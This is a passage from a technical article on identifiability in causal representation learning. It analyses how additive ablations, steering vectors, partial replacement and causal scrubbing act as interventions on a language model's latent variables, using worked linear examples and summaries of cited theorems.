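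Here noise is added only to the embeddings, and to many of their coordinates at once, whereas most theorems assume a single target. The equation at a later site stays the same, but the noise passes through nonlinear layers before reaching it, so the result is not the site's usual value plus independent noise. For example, if the site squares an embedding coordinate $a$, noise $\varepsilon$ turns $a^2$ into $a^2+2a\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$, and the middle term depends on $a$. A pure noise intervention on a site therefore requires adding the noise at that site. The restoration in the third run replaces a value with one that still carries information about the prompt.

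### Why any causal graph fits

The table shows what an analyst who sees only $x$ could learn from additions to the running example's equations. It writes matrices row by row.

| Addition | Change in the mean of $x$ | Change in the precision matrix of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to $z_1$ | (6, 0) | none |
| 3 to $z_2$ | (3, −3) | none |
| noise of variance 3 to $z_1$ | none | −3/16 · [[1, 1], [1, 1]] |
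| noise of variance 3 to $z_2$ | none | −3/4 · [[0, 0], [0, 1]] |

Only the random additions change the precision matrix, and they change it by a matrix of rank 1. When a researcher resampled $z_2$, the change had rank 2, and this is how the analyst could tell that $z_2$ had a parent. Buchholz and colleagues explain that the rank is 2 only if the intervention changes the target's weights on its parents. Added noise does not, so in the latent variables the last row is

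$$-\tfrac34\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which depends on them only through $z_2-z_1$. To an analyst who takes the edit for a hard intervention, it looks like an intervention on a parentless variable equal to $z_2-z_1$. That variable is the noise term $e_2$.

The same analyst would read off $x_1+x_2=2z_1$ from the third row, conclude that this variable has no parents either, and report two independent variables with no arrow between them. The report would match the rival model from the background section, with $w_1=2+e_1$, $w_2=e_2$, $x_1=2w_1+w_2$ and $x_2=-w_2$. Neither ordinary data nor the four new datasets can exclude this model. For example, adding 3 to $w_2$ moves the observations by $(3,-3)$, as does adding 3 to $z_2$.

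Models with other graphs fit the data equally well. For example, let $w_2=e_2$ cause $w_1=2+5w_2+e_1$, and let $x_1=2w_1-9w_2$ and $x_2=-w_2$. The arrow now points the other way and its weight of 5 is arbitrary, but the observations are the same in every dataset.

Buchholz and colleagues show that this happens in general for linear causal equations. Collect the weights in a matrix $A$ and the noise terms, including anything added to them, in a vector $n$. Then $z=Az+n$, so

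$$x=f\big((I-A)^{-1}n\big).$$

Now choose any other matrix $\tilde A$ whose graph has no loops, and define

$$\tilde z=(I-\tilde A)^{-1}n,\qquad \tilde f(\tilde z)=f\big((I-A)^{-1}(I-\tilde A)\,\tilde z\big).$$

Substituting the first definition into the second gives $f((I-A)^{-1}n)$, which is $x$. The new mixing function $\tilde f$ undoes the false graph and applies the true one. The same $\tilde f$ works for every dataset because $A$ doesn't change between them. If an intervention removed an arrow, $A$ would differ in that dataset, and one fixed $\tilde f$ could not in general compensate for an arbitrary false graph.

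(Taken literally, the condition that every intervention is a pure noise intervention can never hold for a full set of targets, since some variable has no parents and their definition counts a change in its noise as a perfect intervention. The derivation only needs $A$ to stay fixed, so it covers that variable too.)

Von Kügelgen and colleagues make a related point without assuming linear equations. They consider a model that treats the noise terms as the latent variables, and call it a spurious ICA solution. ICA, or independent component analysis, is a family of methods that look for independent sources behind a set of observations. When an intervention only replaces a noise term, the spurious solution fits the new data as well as the true model does. They give this as a reason for requiring perfect interventions.

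No variable has parents in the spurious solution, so every addition is a hard intervention in that solution. An analyst who wrongly assumes hard interventions may therefore find that the data meet all the premises of a theorem, and may then recover the noise terms up to order and scale, with no way to detect the mistake from the data.

### What additions do recover

Buchholz and colleagues prove that one intervention on each latent variable is enough to recover the latent variables up to a linear map, when those variables are normally distributed, the equations relating them are linear and the mixing is nonlinear. The theorem allows interventions that change only the noise terms, including shifts.

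For shifts the reason is easy to see. The unknown mixing cancels from the ratio of densities, as it did for resampling. Adding 3 to $z_1$ and adding 3 to $z_2$ give the log ratios

$$3e_1-\tfrac92=3(z_1-2)-\tfrac92 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3e_2-\tfrac92=3(z_2-z_1)-\tfrac92.$$

Two classifiers, one for each shift, therefore give two different linear functions of $z_1$ and $z_2$, which together contain all the information in the pair, even when $f$ is strongly nonlinear. The guarantee holds only up to a linear map because the classifiers compute the noise terms rather than $z_1$ and $z_2$ themselves.

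Adding noise reveals a little less than adding a vector. If the noise added to $z_2$ has variance 3, the log ratio is $\tfrac38e_2^2-\ln2$, so a classifier recovers $e_2^2$. The analyst then has to use the smoothness of $f$ to determine the sign of $e_2$ for each observation.

The theorem depends on the normal distribution. In a counterexample by Buchholz and colleagues, two independent variables are uniform between −1 and 1, and each intervention makes one of them uniform between −3 and 3, which can be done by adding −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability. A nonlinear map turns all three datasets into those of a model in which the first variable causes the second, so the data do not identify the latent variables even up to a linear map. There is no particular reason to expect activations in a trained network to be normally distributed or to depend linearly on one another.

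Nonlinear causal equations can also help if the mixing is linear. Let $z_2=z_1^2+e_2$ and keep $x_1=z_1+z_2$. Treating the noise terms as the latent variables would then require $x_1=z_1+z_1^2+e_2$, which is not linear in $z_1$ and $e_2$, so an analyst who knows that the mixing is linear can reject that solution. Varici and colleagues prove that, with linear mixing and sufficiently nonlinear causal equations, one soft intervention per variable identifies the graph and each variable up to mixing with its surrounding parents. For linear mixing and causal equations of any form, they prove that interventions satisfying a certain condition recover the ancestor relations. That condition has to exclude additions in linear models, because every graph fits in that case.

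This case is more hopeful for language models, because many researchers believe that activations encode concepts linearly. If they do, and if the concepts are related nonlinearly, the argument that any graph fits does not apply.

A more modest goal is to find out which variables an intervention affected. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is possible when the equations and the mixing are linear and at most one noise term is normal. The method works with fewer datasets than variables and with several targets at once. Independent component analysis expresses each noise term, scaled to variance 1, as a weighted sum of the observations. If a term's weights are the same in two datasets, apart from sign, the equation of its variable did not change. In the running example $e_2=-x_2$, and if the standard deviation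 of $e_2$ doubled, the scaled term would become $-x_2/2$.

However, additive ablations do not quite fit this result. The result assumes that every noise term has mean zero, so it does not cover adding a fixed vector. It also assumes that each term's distribution keeps the same shape across datasets, but adding normal noise to a non-normal term changes the shape as well as the spread.

### Steering vectors and internal variables

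If adding $\alpha v$ makes a model more polite as $\alpha$ grows, the steering experiment has found what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. This does not establish the stronger claim that the model has an internal politeness variable and $v$ is its direction. The vector may combine several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, or the edit may work through a shortcut that the model does not normally use. Given the results on pure noise interventions, the additions might also reveal only the noise terms, even if each vector shifted exactly one variable and the researcher recorded the full distribution of later activations.

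Researchers who judge a vector by the model's output have even less information. Suppose the output depends only on $x_1+x_2$. Adding $(3,3)$ or $(5,1)$ raises this sum by 6, so the output is the same either way. Both vectors raise $z_1$ by 3, but $(5,1)$ also raises $z_2$ by 2.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) generalize this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For a small addition $\alpha v$, the output changes by approximately $\alpha Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activations. If $Jv_0=0$ for some nonzero vector $v_0$, then adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ leaves this change the same. But $J$ differs between prompts, and the proof does not show that a single nonzero $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0=0$ on every prompt.

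Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in two language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector changed the trait scores little. The average difference over ten random vectors was between 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations, and they count anything below 0.2 as negligible. In a larger test with 50 perpendicular directions, three of the ten averages were above that threshold, the highest at 0.29.

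They also compared mean-difference vectors with the first principal component of the activations, the direction in which the activations vary most. The two often pointed in very different directions but gave trait scores within about 0.25 standard deviations of each other. These comparisons are weak evidence that many vectors steer equally well, because two vectors that do nothing would also give similar scores. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and in the linear approximation reversing a vector reverses its effect, so similar scores for all ten pairs suggest that some of the effects were small.

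Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, provide better evidence, because they measured whether the vectors worked. They built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors from all seven types had the desired effect on average, but often differed in direction. The effect also varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the intended one. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, likewise found that several distinct directions can control one behaviour about equally well. They also found that five dimensions are not enough to control another behaviour reliably.

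### A method that identifies steering vectors

Steering vectors can be identifiable when the data contain more than separate sets of shifted and ordinary activations. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, developed the method for pairs of texts mentioned earlier. They assume activations are a linear function of the concepts, so the difference between two activations is the same linear function of the changes in those concepts. The method learns to rebuild these differences from as few concept changes as possible.

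Without the preference for few changes, they can prove recovery only up to a linear map, as Buchholz and colleagues do for additions. They show that steering would then require further labelled examples. With the preference, the learned vectors match the true steering vectors up to order and scale. This requires at least as many activations as varying concepts and, for each concept, pairs that leave it unchanged but together include changes in all the others.

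That last requirement fails if every change spreads to a variable's descendants. In the running example, a change in $e_1$ alters both $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a change in $e_2$ alters only $z_2$, so no pair changes $z_1$ alone. Each pair differs in only one noise term but sometimes in both $z_1$ and $z_2$, so a method that prefers few changes would choose the noise terms. The vectors it found would be multiples of $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$, which include the effects on descendants. To find $(1,1)$, the vector for $z_1$ alone, the method needs pairs of texts in which $z_1$ changes and $z_2$ does not.

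In tests on a model with 2 billion parameters, the learned variables had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true concepts on simple word pairs. When two concepts were correlated, the score stayed at 0.90, compared with 0.58 for the best ordinary sparse autoencoder. On four real-world datasets, the scores were lower, between 0.62 and 0.82. A vector learned from words for occupations to turn English into French also worked on words for household objects.

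### How much identification control requires

Much of the ambiguity is harmless for someone who only wants to control a model. The derivation by Buchholz and colleagues holds for every value of the noise terms, so all the rival models give the same predictions for untried additions, such as adding 3 to both equations. Their predictions differ for edits that cut an arrow. For example, setting $z_2$ to 0 in the true model makes both neurons equal to $z_1$, whereas setting $w_2$ to 0 in the rival model without arrows makes $x_2$ zero and $x_1$ equal to $2w_1$. So data from additions can support predictions about further additions in a linear model, but they cannot determine the effect of zero ablating the same variable.

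Joshi and colleagues similarly defend steering by suggesting that it may need only a subspace that holds a group of related concepts, even if the concepts inside it aren't separated. Consistent with this, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues found that when they gave their autoencoder more dimensions than there were varying concepts, steering became more accurate even though the correlation with the true concepts dropped substantially.

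Some subspaces are also better for steering than others. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) takes the directions of linear probes, which are classifiers that detect a concept from activations, and restricts them to a 128-dimensional subspace with a large effect on later computation. The restricted directions are much better for steering and detect the concept nearly as well. Part of each original direction evidently helped with detection but had little effect on the output, which is expected if many vectors have nearly the same effects.

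Identifying a subspace is a stronger result than identifying concepts up to a linear map, because a linear map can mix every concept with every other. With the "happiness" vector, for example, a subspace that contains both mood and willingness to comply is too large if the goal is to change only mood.

Adding a vector may not work even when the right subspace has been found. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studies how language models choose between values that belong to different contexts, such as the world inside a painting. Adding a vector did no better than adding random vectors of the same length. Replacing the activation's component in a learned subspace of at most four dimensions, while keeping the rest of the activation, gave full control.

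## Conditional and partial replacement as soft interventions

Adding a vector to an activation leaves its dependence on its parents unchanged, while fully replacing the activation removes that dependence. Several other edits change the dependence without removing it, so they are soft interventions in the narrow sense.

### Four edits and the dependence they leave

The simplest edit multiplies an activation by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Partial replacement moves the activation a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards its value on another, independently drawn input:

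$$\tilde h(u)=(1-\lambda)\,h(u)+\lambda\,h(U').$$

Asiaee's method for shrinking networks can use affine replacement, which sets the replacement activation to $\beta+B\,h_K(u)$. Here $h_K(u)$ lists the activations of the kept units in the same layer, and $\beta$ and $B$ are fixed.

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022 to test explanations of networks, resamples only among inputs that are equivalent under the explanation being tested. Let $c(u)$ be the only feature of the input $u$ that matters at the site, according to the explanation. The researcher draws $U'$ at random from the inputs with $c(U')=c(u)$ and inserts $h(U')$.

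The table shows each edit applied to $z_2$ in the running example, with $\lambda=1/2$. A prime marks an independent copy. The affine replacement is the best linear prediction of $z_2$ from $z_1$. The explanation under test is that all that matters about $z_1$ is whether it is above or below its mean.

| Edit of $z_2$ | New equation | Variance of $z_2$ | Covariance with $z_1$ | Correlation with $z_1$ |
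|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $z_1+e_2$ | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Halve the parent's weight | $0.5z_1+e_2$ | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Scale by half | $0.5z_1+0.5e_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Move halfway | $0.5z_1+0.5e_2+0.5z_2'$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Affine replacement | $z_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causal scrubbing | $z_1'+e_2'$, with $z_1'$ on the same side of 2 as $z_1$ | 2 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

Scaling halves the weight on $z_1$ but leaves the correlation at 0.71, because it shrinks the noise by the same factor. It weakens the effect of $z_2$ on later layers without removing any information, since anyone who knows $\lambda$ can divide by it to recover $z_2$. A researcher who wants $0.5z_1+e_2$ has to scale only the parent's contribution, for instance by halving the weight on one connection.

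Affine replacement makes the dependence exact rather than weakening it. For the earlier neurons $a=u_1+u_2$ and $b=u_1+u_3$, whose inputs are independent with variance 1, the best linear replacement for $a$ is $b/2$. This keeps the covariance with $b$ at 1, but it drops $u_2$ and brings in $u_3$, which did not affect $a$ before. Buchholz and colleagues do not allow an intervention to add parents, so their theorem does not cover this edit. The new value also has no noise of its own, so it has no joint density with $b$.

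Affine replacement does not necessarily reduce accuracy less than replacement with a constant, either. In a small image classifier with 84.6% accuracy, Asiaee replaced between a quarter and three quarters of the units in one layer. Before any retraining, affine replacement cut accuracy to between 2.6% and 4.4%, while removing units at random kept it above 83%. After ten epochs of retraining, accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of the original for every method. Asiaee suggests that affine replacement can overfit the sample used to choose its coefficients.

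### When causal scrubbing becomes a hard intervention

If $c$ is a function of the target's parents, causal scrubbing replaces $p(z_i\mid z_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})$ with $p(z_i\mid c)$. A coarser $c$ preserves less of the dependence of $z_i$ on its parents.

At one extreme, $c$ contains the exact values of all the parents. The inserted value then has the same distribution given the parents as the original value, so the new dataset is another sample from the original distribution. In a network without internal noise, the parents determine the activation, so the edit changes nothing. At the other extreme, the site is irrelevant under the explanation, so all inputs count as equivalent. Causal scrubbing is then unconditional resampling, which is a hard intervention.

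More generally, the intervention is hard whenever the distribution of the inserted value does not depend on the parents, even if the value still carries information about the input. For example, matching on the sign of $e_2$ would make the new $z_2$ independent of $z_1$, because $e_2$ and $z_1$ are independent, but the new $z_2$ would still tend to be higher when $e_2$ is positive.

In the table's example, the inserted value is independent of $z_1$ on each side of the mean. A researcher could therefore keep only the inputs with $z_1>2$ and treat the edit as a hard intervention on that subset. The ordinary data used for comparison would have to come from the same subset. There $z_1$ follows half of a normal distribution, so a theorem that assumes normal variables would no longer apply.

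Using both sides together makes the new density of $z_2$ given $z_1$ jump at $z_1=2$, which violates Varici and colleagues' assumption that densities have continuous derivatives. Any explanation based on a yes-or-no feature of a continuous parent causes the same kind of jump. A full causal scrubbing test also resamples at many sites at once, while most theorems allow only one target per dataset.

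### Why the target stays mixed with its parent

Suppose an intervention changes the equation for $z_2$ to $0.5z_1+e_2$. The covariance matrix becomes $\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1.25\end{pmatrix}$, and the precision matrix changes by

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.25&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.75&0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is $-0.25$, so the rank is 2. The intervention removed the term for $z_2-z_1$ and added one for $z_2-0.5z_1$, and these combinations are not multiples of each other. A hard intervention on $z_2$ also gives rank 2. The rank shows that the target has a parent, but not whether the parent still influences it.

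Suppose the analyst has already recovered $z_1$ from an intervention on it. For any number $k$, define $\hat z_2=z_2+kz_1$. Its equations are

$$\hat z_2=(1+k)z_1+e_2\ \text{ before, and }\ \hat z_2=(0.5+k)z_1+e_2\ \text{ after.}$$

This is again a soft intervention on a variable with parent $z_1$. A mixing function that first subtracts $kz_1$ produces the same observations as the true model, so no amount of data can determine $k$. Zhang and colleagues make the same point for general soft interventions. If there is an arrow from one variable to another, adding the first to the second always gives another valid explanation of the data.

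If $k=-1$, the ordinary data has no arrow, and the intervention would have to create one. Theorems that assume interventions add no new parents exclude this case, which is why the causal order can still be identifiable.

If $k=-0.5$, then $\hat z_2$ depends on $z_1$ before the intervention and equals $e_2$ after it, as it would under a hard intervention. The soft intervention on $z_2$ therefore produces the same data as a hard intervention on $z_2-0.5z_1$. An analyst who assumes the intervention was hard will look for a combination uncorrelated with $z_1$, find $z_2-0.5z_1$, and have no way to notice the mistake.

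The error equals the weight that the intervention left in place. With $z_2=0.001z_1+e_2$, the analyst would recover $z_2-0.001z_1$, which is close enough to $z_2$ for most purposes. Jin and Syrgkanis are right that soft interventions do not have the exact guarantee of the hard ones they approximate, but treating a nearly hard intervention as hard causes little error in this model.

### From causal order to surrounding parents

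The main theorems for soft interventions leave different amounts of this ambiguity. In the table, "mixed with" means that a recovered variable may contain the named variables as well as the true one.

| Result | Causal equations | Mixing | Graph | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues | linear, normal noise | smooth, injective | causal order | mixed with ancestors |
| Varici and colleagues, general | any form, under a condition on the interventions | linear | causal order | mixed with ancestors |
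| Varici and colleagues, nonlinear | sufficiently nonlinear | linear | full | mixed with surrounding parents |
| Zhang and colleagues | nonlinear | polynomial | causal order, or full under a further assumption | mixed with ancestors |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | any smooth form | smooth, injective | full | mixed with surrounding parents |
| *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* | nonlinear, normal noise | smooth, injective | full | mixed with surrounding parents |

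Buchholz and colleagues themselves claim to identify only the causal order and which variable each intervention targets; the entry for their variables follows a comparison by Varici and colleagues. Buchholz and colleagues exclude pure noise interventions, under which any graph fits, and note that soft interventions do not identify the full graph even with linear mixing.

A chain shows why. Add $z_3=z_2+e_3$ to the running example, and let an intervention on $z_3$ halve the weight on $z_2$. In terms of $\hat z_2=z_2+z_1$, the equation for $z_3$ is

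$$z_3=\hat z_2-z_1+e_3\ \text{ before, and }\ z_3=0.5\hat z_2-0.5z_1+e_3\ \text{ after.}$$

A model with an extra arrow from $z_1$ to $z_3$ therefore fits all the data. It has the same causal order as the chain but a different graph.

Varici and colleagues state their conditions in terms of the score, the gradient of the log density. For normal variables with linear equations, the change in the score is the change in the precision matrix times $z$, up to sign. For other models, the rank of the change in the score is the number of linearly independent vectors it takes as values as $z$ varies.

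The general result in the table uses their weaker condition, that the score changes along the target and along each parent are not multiples of one another. In linear normal models, this holds if the intervention changes the weight on every parent, as scaling and partial replacement do.

The stronger condition, which gives the nonlinear result, is that the rank equals the number of the target's parents plus one. In the false model above, $z_3$ has two parents, so the rank would have to be 3. It is only 2 because the intervention halves both weights together, so the condition excludes the false model. The condition also excludes every linear normal model in which some variable has two or more parents, since the rank there never exceeds 2. Varici and colleagues prove that the condition holds for a class of models with additive noise whose causal equations are two-layer neural networks.

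The stronger condition also limits the mixing to surrounding parents, which are parents of both the variable and all its children. In the chain, mixing $z_1$ into $z_2$ would require an extra arrow from $z_1$ to $z_3$, which the condition rules out.

As another example, suppose $z_1$ causes $z_2$ and $z_3$, which both cause $z_4$. The analyst recovers $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ up to scale, because none of them has a surrounding parent. The recovered $z_4$ may contain $z_2$ and $z_3$, because a variable without children is surrounded by all its parents. If the analyst knew only the causal order, $z_2$ and $z_3$ could each contain some $z_1$, and $z_4$ could contain all the others.

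Zhang and colleagues instead assume what they call linear interventional faithfulness. An intervention must affect the target and its most direct children in a way that adding multiples of certain other variables cannot cancel. Their example is $z_2=\beta z_1^2+e_2$, where $z_1$ has mean 0 and an intervention changes its variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\tau^2$. For every $k$, the intervention changes the mean of $z_2+kz_1$ from $\beta\sigma^2$ to $\beta\tau^2$. The running example violates the assumption because no intervention on $z_1$ changes $z_2-z_1=e_2$.

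They prove that the recovered model predicts the effect of combining interventions on different targets, even when its variables are still mixed. For instance, if $\hat z_2=z_2+kz_1$, the rival model still implies $z_2=0.5z_1+e_2$ after the intervention, whatever happens to $z_1$. As with additions, it would mispredict a zero ablation, because setting $\hat z_2$ to 0 sets $z_2$ to $-kz_1$.

They tested such predictions on cells in which researchers had activated one or two genes. A model trained on unmodified cells and cells with one activated gene predicted gene expression for 112 pairs of activated genes with an average $R^2$ of 0.98 over all genes, and 0.88 over the 20 genes that responded most. (An $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect fit.) For some pairs, though, the model generated a different subpopulation of cells from the one observed.

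### An ambiguity that more soft interventions do not remove

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that collecting more soft interventions doesn't, in general, separate a variable from its surrounding parents. Their positive result allows almost any causal equations and mixing, but requires several sufficiently different soft interventions on each variable, grouped by target. Their negative result is that, even assuming faithfulness, for every model and collection of datasets that meet these conditions, another model also meets them, fits the data, and has recovered variables that depend on all their surrounding parents.

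They prove a similar pair of results for linear equations and linear mixing with non-normal noise, where the datasets can differ in any number of equations. Their algorithm for this case recovered the correct graph in about 80% of simulated models. In one model they examined closely, it accurately recovered the variables that had no surrounding parents. Each of the other recovered variables was close to some mixture of the true variable and its surrounding parents, but much further from the true variable alone, as the theorem predicts.

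The April 2026 revision of *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* achieves the same grade of recovery under nonlinear mixing without requiring single targets or known groups. Interventions may be hard or soft and may change several equations at once. This flexibility suits causal scrubbing and edits to neurons that carry several concepts. The earlier version claimed a stronger guarantee than Jin and Syrgkanis's, but the revision withdraws this claim.

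The proof finds the causal order from third derivatives of the log density. If the noise is normal and additive, each equation contributes a term

$$-\frac{(z_i-m_i(z_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}))^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

A variable without children appears only in its own term. The second derivative with respect to $z_i$ is therefore the constant $-1/\sigma_i^2$, and differentiating it again by any variable gives 0. If $z_i$ has children with nonlinear equations, the second derivative is generally not constant. The analyst can identify a childless variable and its parents, set that variable aside, and repeat.

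This requires the datasets to differ in enough ways, including in their third derivatives. If all the causal equations are linear in every dataset, the third derivatives vanish and the method fails, so the theorem does not cover the running example. It also assumes independent noise terms, which activations in a trained network usually do not have.

### An edited range that no longer depends on ancestors

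Ahuja and colleagues show that a soft intervention can sometimes do as well as a hard one. It only has to make the range of values that the target can take independent of the target's ancestors, even if the target itself still depends on them. In their pictures of two balls, for example, if the first ball strongly influences the second, it limits where the second can be. Weakening the influence may be enough to let the second ball appear anywhere in the picture, even if some positions remain more likely than others.

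Suppose $z_1$ and $e_2$ are uniform between 0 and 1, so that $z_2=z_1+e_2$ lies between $z_1$ and $z_1+1$. Suppose also that after an intervention, $z_2$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 2 for every $z_1$, although it still tends to be higher when $z_1$ is higher. The possible pairs $(z_1,z_2)$ then fill a rectangle. Replacing $z_2$ with $z_2+kz_1$ turns this rectangle into a slanted parallelogram unless $k=0$, so requiring a rectangle removes the ambiguity.

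The rival models of Jin and Syrgkanis need not satisfy this requirement, so the two results are compatible. Ahuja and colleagues also assume polynomial mixing and bounded variables. Normal variables are unbounded, so every combination of $z_1$ and $z_2$ can take any value before and after the intervention, and its range carries no information.

The theorem guarantees recovery up to shift and scale only if the target's range is independent of the range of every other latent variable. This condition is harder to meet when the target has children, because their ranges can still depend on it. If the condition holds for only some of the other variables, the recovered variable may be a mixture of several true ones.

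Ahuja and colleagues did not test the theorem on soft interventions, but they tested the rectangle requirement on ordinary data with polynomial mixing. The average correlation score was between 91 and 99 for independent uniform variables and was also high for correlated ones. It fell to between 59 and 73 when the latent variables caused one another and their ranges were dependent.

Most partial edits do not meet the condition. In the uniform example, halving $z_2$ gives it a range from $0.5z_1$ to $0.5z_1+0.5$, which still depends on $z_1$. Moving $z_2$ halfway towards its value on another input has the same problem. Causal scrubbing meets the condition only if the activation has the same range in every class of equivalent inputs.

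A simple alternative is to replace the activation completely, but only on a random share of runs. If a researcher resamples $z_2$ on one run in ten, its covariance with $z_1$ falls by only a tenth, but $z_2$ can now take any value between 0 and 2 whatever the value of $z_1$. With so few replacements, the corners of the rectangle contain few samples, and the researcher would need a large dataset to see its shape.

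### Staying close to ordinary activations

Partial and conditional edits tend to keep activations closer to the combinations that ordinary inputs produce. In the running example with normal noise, $z_2$ differs from $z_1$ by more than 3 in about 0.3% of ordinary samples. Fully resampling $z_2$ raises this share to 8%. Causal scrubbing with the two classes above gives about 2%, and moving $z_2$ halfway towards an independent draw leaves it at 0.3%.

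Partial replacement gives a weaker guarantee than full resampling. After full resampling, an analyst who has recovered $z_1$ can recover $z_2$ up to scale. If the analyst treats a partial replacement the same way, they recover $z_2-(1-\lambda)z_1$ instead. The error is $0.5z_1$ when $\lambda=0.5$ and only $0.1z_1$ when $\lambda=0.9$, but at $\lambda=0.9$ about 5% of the pairs differ by more than 3, which removes most of the advantage over full resampling.

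Causal scrubbing also always inserts a value that some input produces, while partial replacement may not. For example, at the toy site with activations 1, 2 and 6, moving halfway from 1 to 6 gives 3.5, which no input produces.

For edits to a network, the price can be lower than the theorems suggest, because the researcher knows $\lambda$. Partial replacement multiplies the weight on $z_1$ by exactly $1-\lambda$. For $\hat z_2=z_2+kz_1$ to have the same property, $k$ would have to satisfy

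$$(1-\lambda)+k=(1-\lambda)(1+k),$$

which simplifies to $k\lambda=0$, so $k=0$. In this linear model, knowing how much of the dependence the edit removed is enough to separate $z_2$ from its parent. That works when the latent variable is the edited activation itself. To move a concept by a known fraction without moving any other, the researcher would already have to know how the network encodes it.

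## How many interventions the theorems require

Most guarantees for hard and soft interventions assume at least one interventional dataset for each latent variable, and the most general ones for hard interventions require two per variable. An ablation study usually edits each attention head in turn, which gives 144 datasets in GPT-2 small, a language model that many such studies use. Whether that is enough depends on how many latent variables there are and which of them each edit changes.

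### Why one intervention per variable

For linear equations and linear mixing, Squires and colleagues prove that $d$ hard interventions on single variables suffice to identify $d$ latent variables, and that fewer can fail. Suppose the only intervention in the running example raises the variance of $e_1$ from 1 to 3. The rival model from the background section, in which $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent, produces the same observations if the variance of $w_1$ rises in the same way. The weight of $z_1$ in the equation for $z_2$ never changes, so a fixed mixing function can absorb it.

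A better choice of target helps, but not enough. Suppose that the only intervention replaces $z_2$ with a fresh normal draw of mean 2 and variance 1. The precision matrix changes by a matrix of rank 2, so the analyst learns that the target has a parent. Squires and colleagues report preliminary computational evidence that the variables themselves remain undetermined in this situation, and the running example confirms it. Define

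$$u_1=2z_2-z_1,\qquad u_2=2z_1+z_2.$$

In ordinary data, $u_2$ equals $u_1$ plus independent noise, and both $u_1$ and the noise have variance 5. After the intervention, $u_1$ has the same distribution as before and $u_2$ is independent of it. The data therefore fit a model in which $u_1$ causes $u_2$ and the hard intervention targeted $u_2$, even though $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both mixtures of $z_1$ and $z_2$.

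Buchholz and colleagues show that, with nonlinear mixing, $d-2$ interventions are too few to recover the latent variables even up to a linear map. Their example has two independent standard normal variables and no interventions. Rotating each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin is a nonlinear map, but it leaves the distribution unchanged because the density is the same in all directions. They leave open whether $d-1$ interventions would suffice.

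Soft interventions can require many more. In linear models, one soft intervention per variable reveals the causal order, but Jin and Syrgkanis prove that recovering the full graph requires a number of single-variable soft interventions proportional to $d^2$ in the worst case.

### What a sweep over heads covers

Editing every head covers every site, but a head is not necessarily one latent variable. Even if each site is treated as a latent variable, a head's output in GPT-2 small is a vector of 64 numbers. The 144 heads together produce 9,216 numbers at each word position, and the model adds them into a vector of 768, so no later layer can recover all 9,216 from the sum.

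In the concept reading, most heads seem to carry several variables. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten learned features most strongly attributed to each head of GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks. One head in layer 10 helps both to copy digits and to complete encoded strings in web addresses. The 90% figure is rough, because ten features are a small sample and the autoencoder may have learned some misleading ones. If each task were a separate variable, there would be at least 274 variables but only 144 datasets.

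Replacing a whole head changes all the variables it carries at once. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that such an ablation shows that the head is important but not which function it serves. Ablating heads one at a time cannot separate two concepts that exist only in the same head, however many prompts the researcher uses, and it cannot completely remove a concept that is spread over two heads.

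Editing single neurons instead of heads may not help. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) summarises, neurons relate to several underlying features whose directions are not perpendicular. Even perpendicular directions are a problem if they do not line up with the neurons. In the running example, the two neurons allow the right number of edits for two concepts, but zeroing either neuron changes both.

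Theorems about several targets do not cover these edits either. They assume that each target gets its own new equation, whereas zeroing one neuron leaves a single number that determines both concepts. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the mixing function also cannot be injective over all combinations of feature values. More interventions don't solve this. The researcher would need to assume something more, such as that only a few features are active at a time.

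### Fixing several variables at once

When an edit sets several latent variables separately, the number of datasets can be much smaller than $d$. When variables are set to constants and the mixing is linear, Bing and colleagues require that, for any two variables, each is fixed in some dataset that leaves the other free. They note that $2\lceil\log_2 d\rceil$ datasets can meet this condition.

For 144 heads, that is 16 datasets. Number the heads in binary, which takes eight digits. For each digit, ablate all heads with a 0 there in one dataset and all heads with a 1 there in another. Any two heads differ in at least one digit, so each of them is constant in some dataset in which the other varies. (Ten datasets are in fact enough. There are 252 ways to choose five datasets out of ten, so each head can have its own choice.)

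A design closer to ordinary practice would ablate all the heads in each of the 12 layers in turn, then the first heads of every layer together, then the second heads, and so on. These 24 datasets also meet the condition. The layer ablations alone do not, because they never separate two heads in the same layer.

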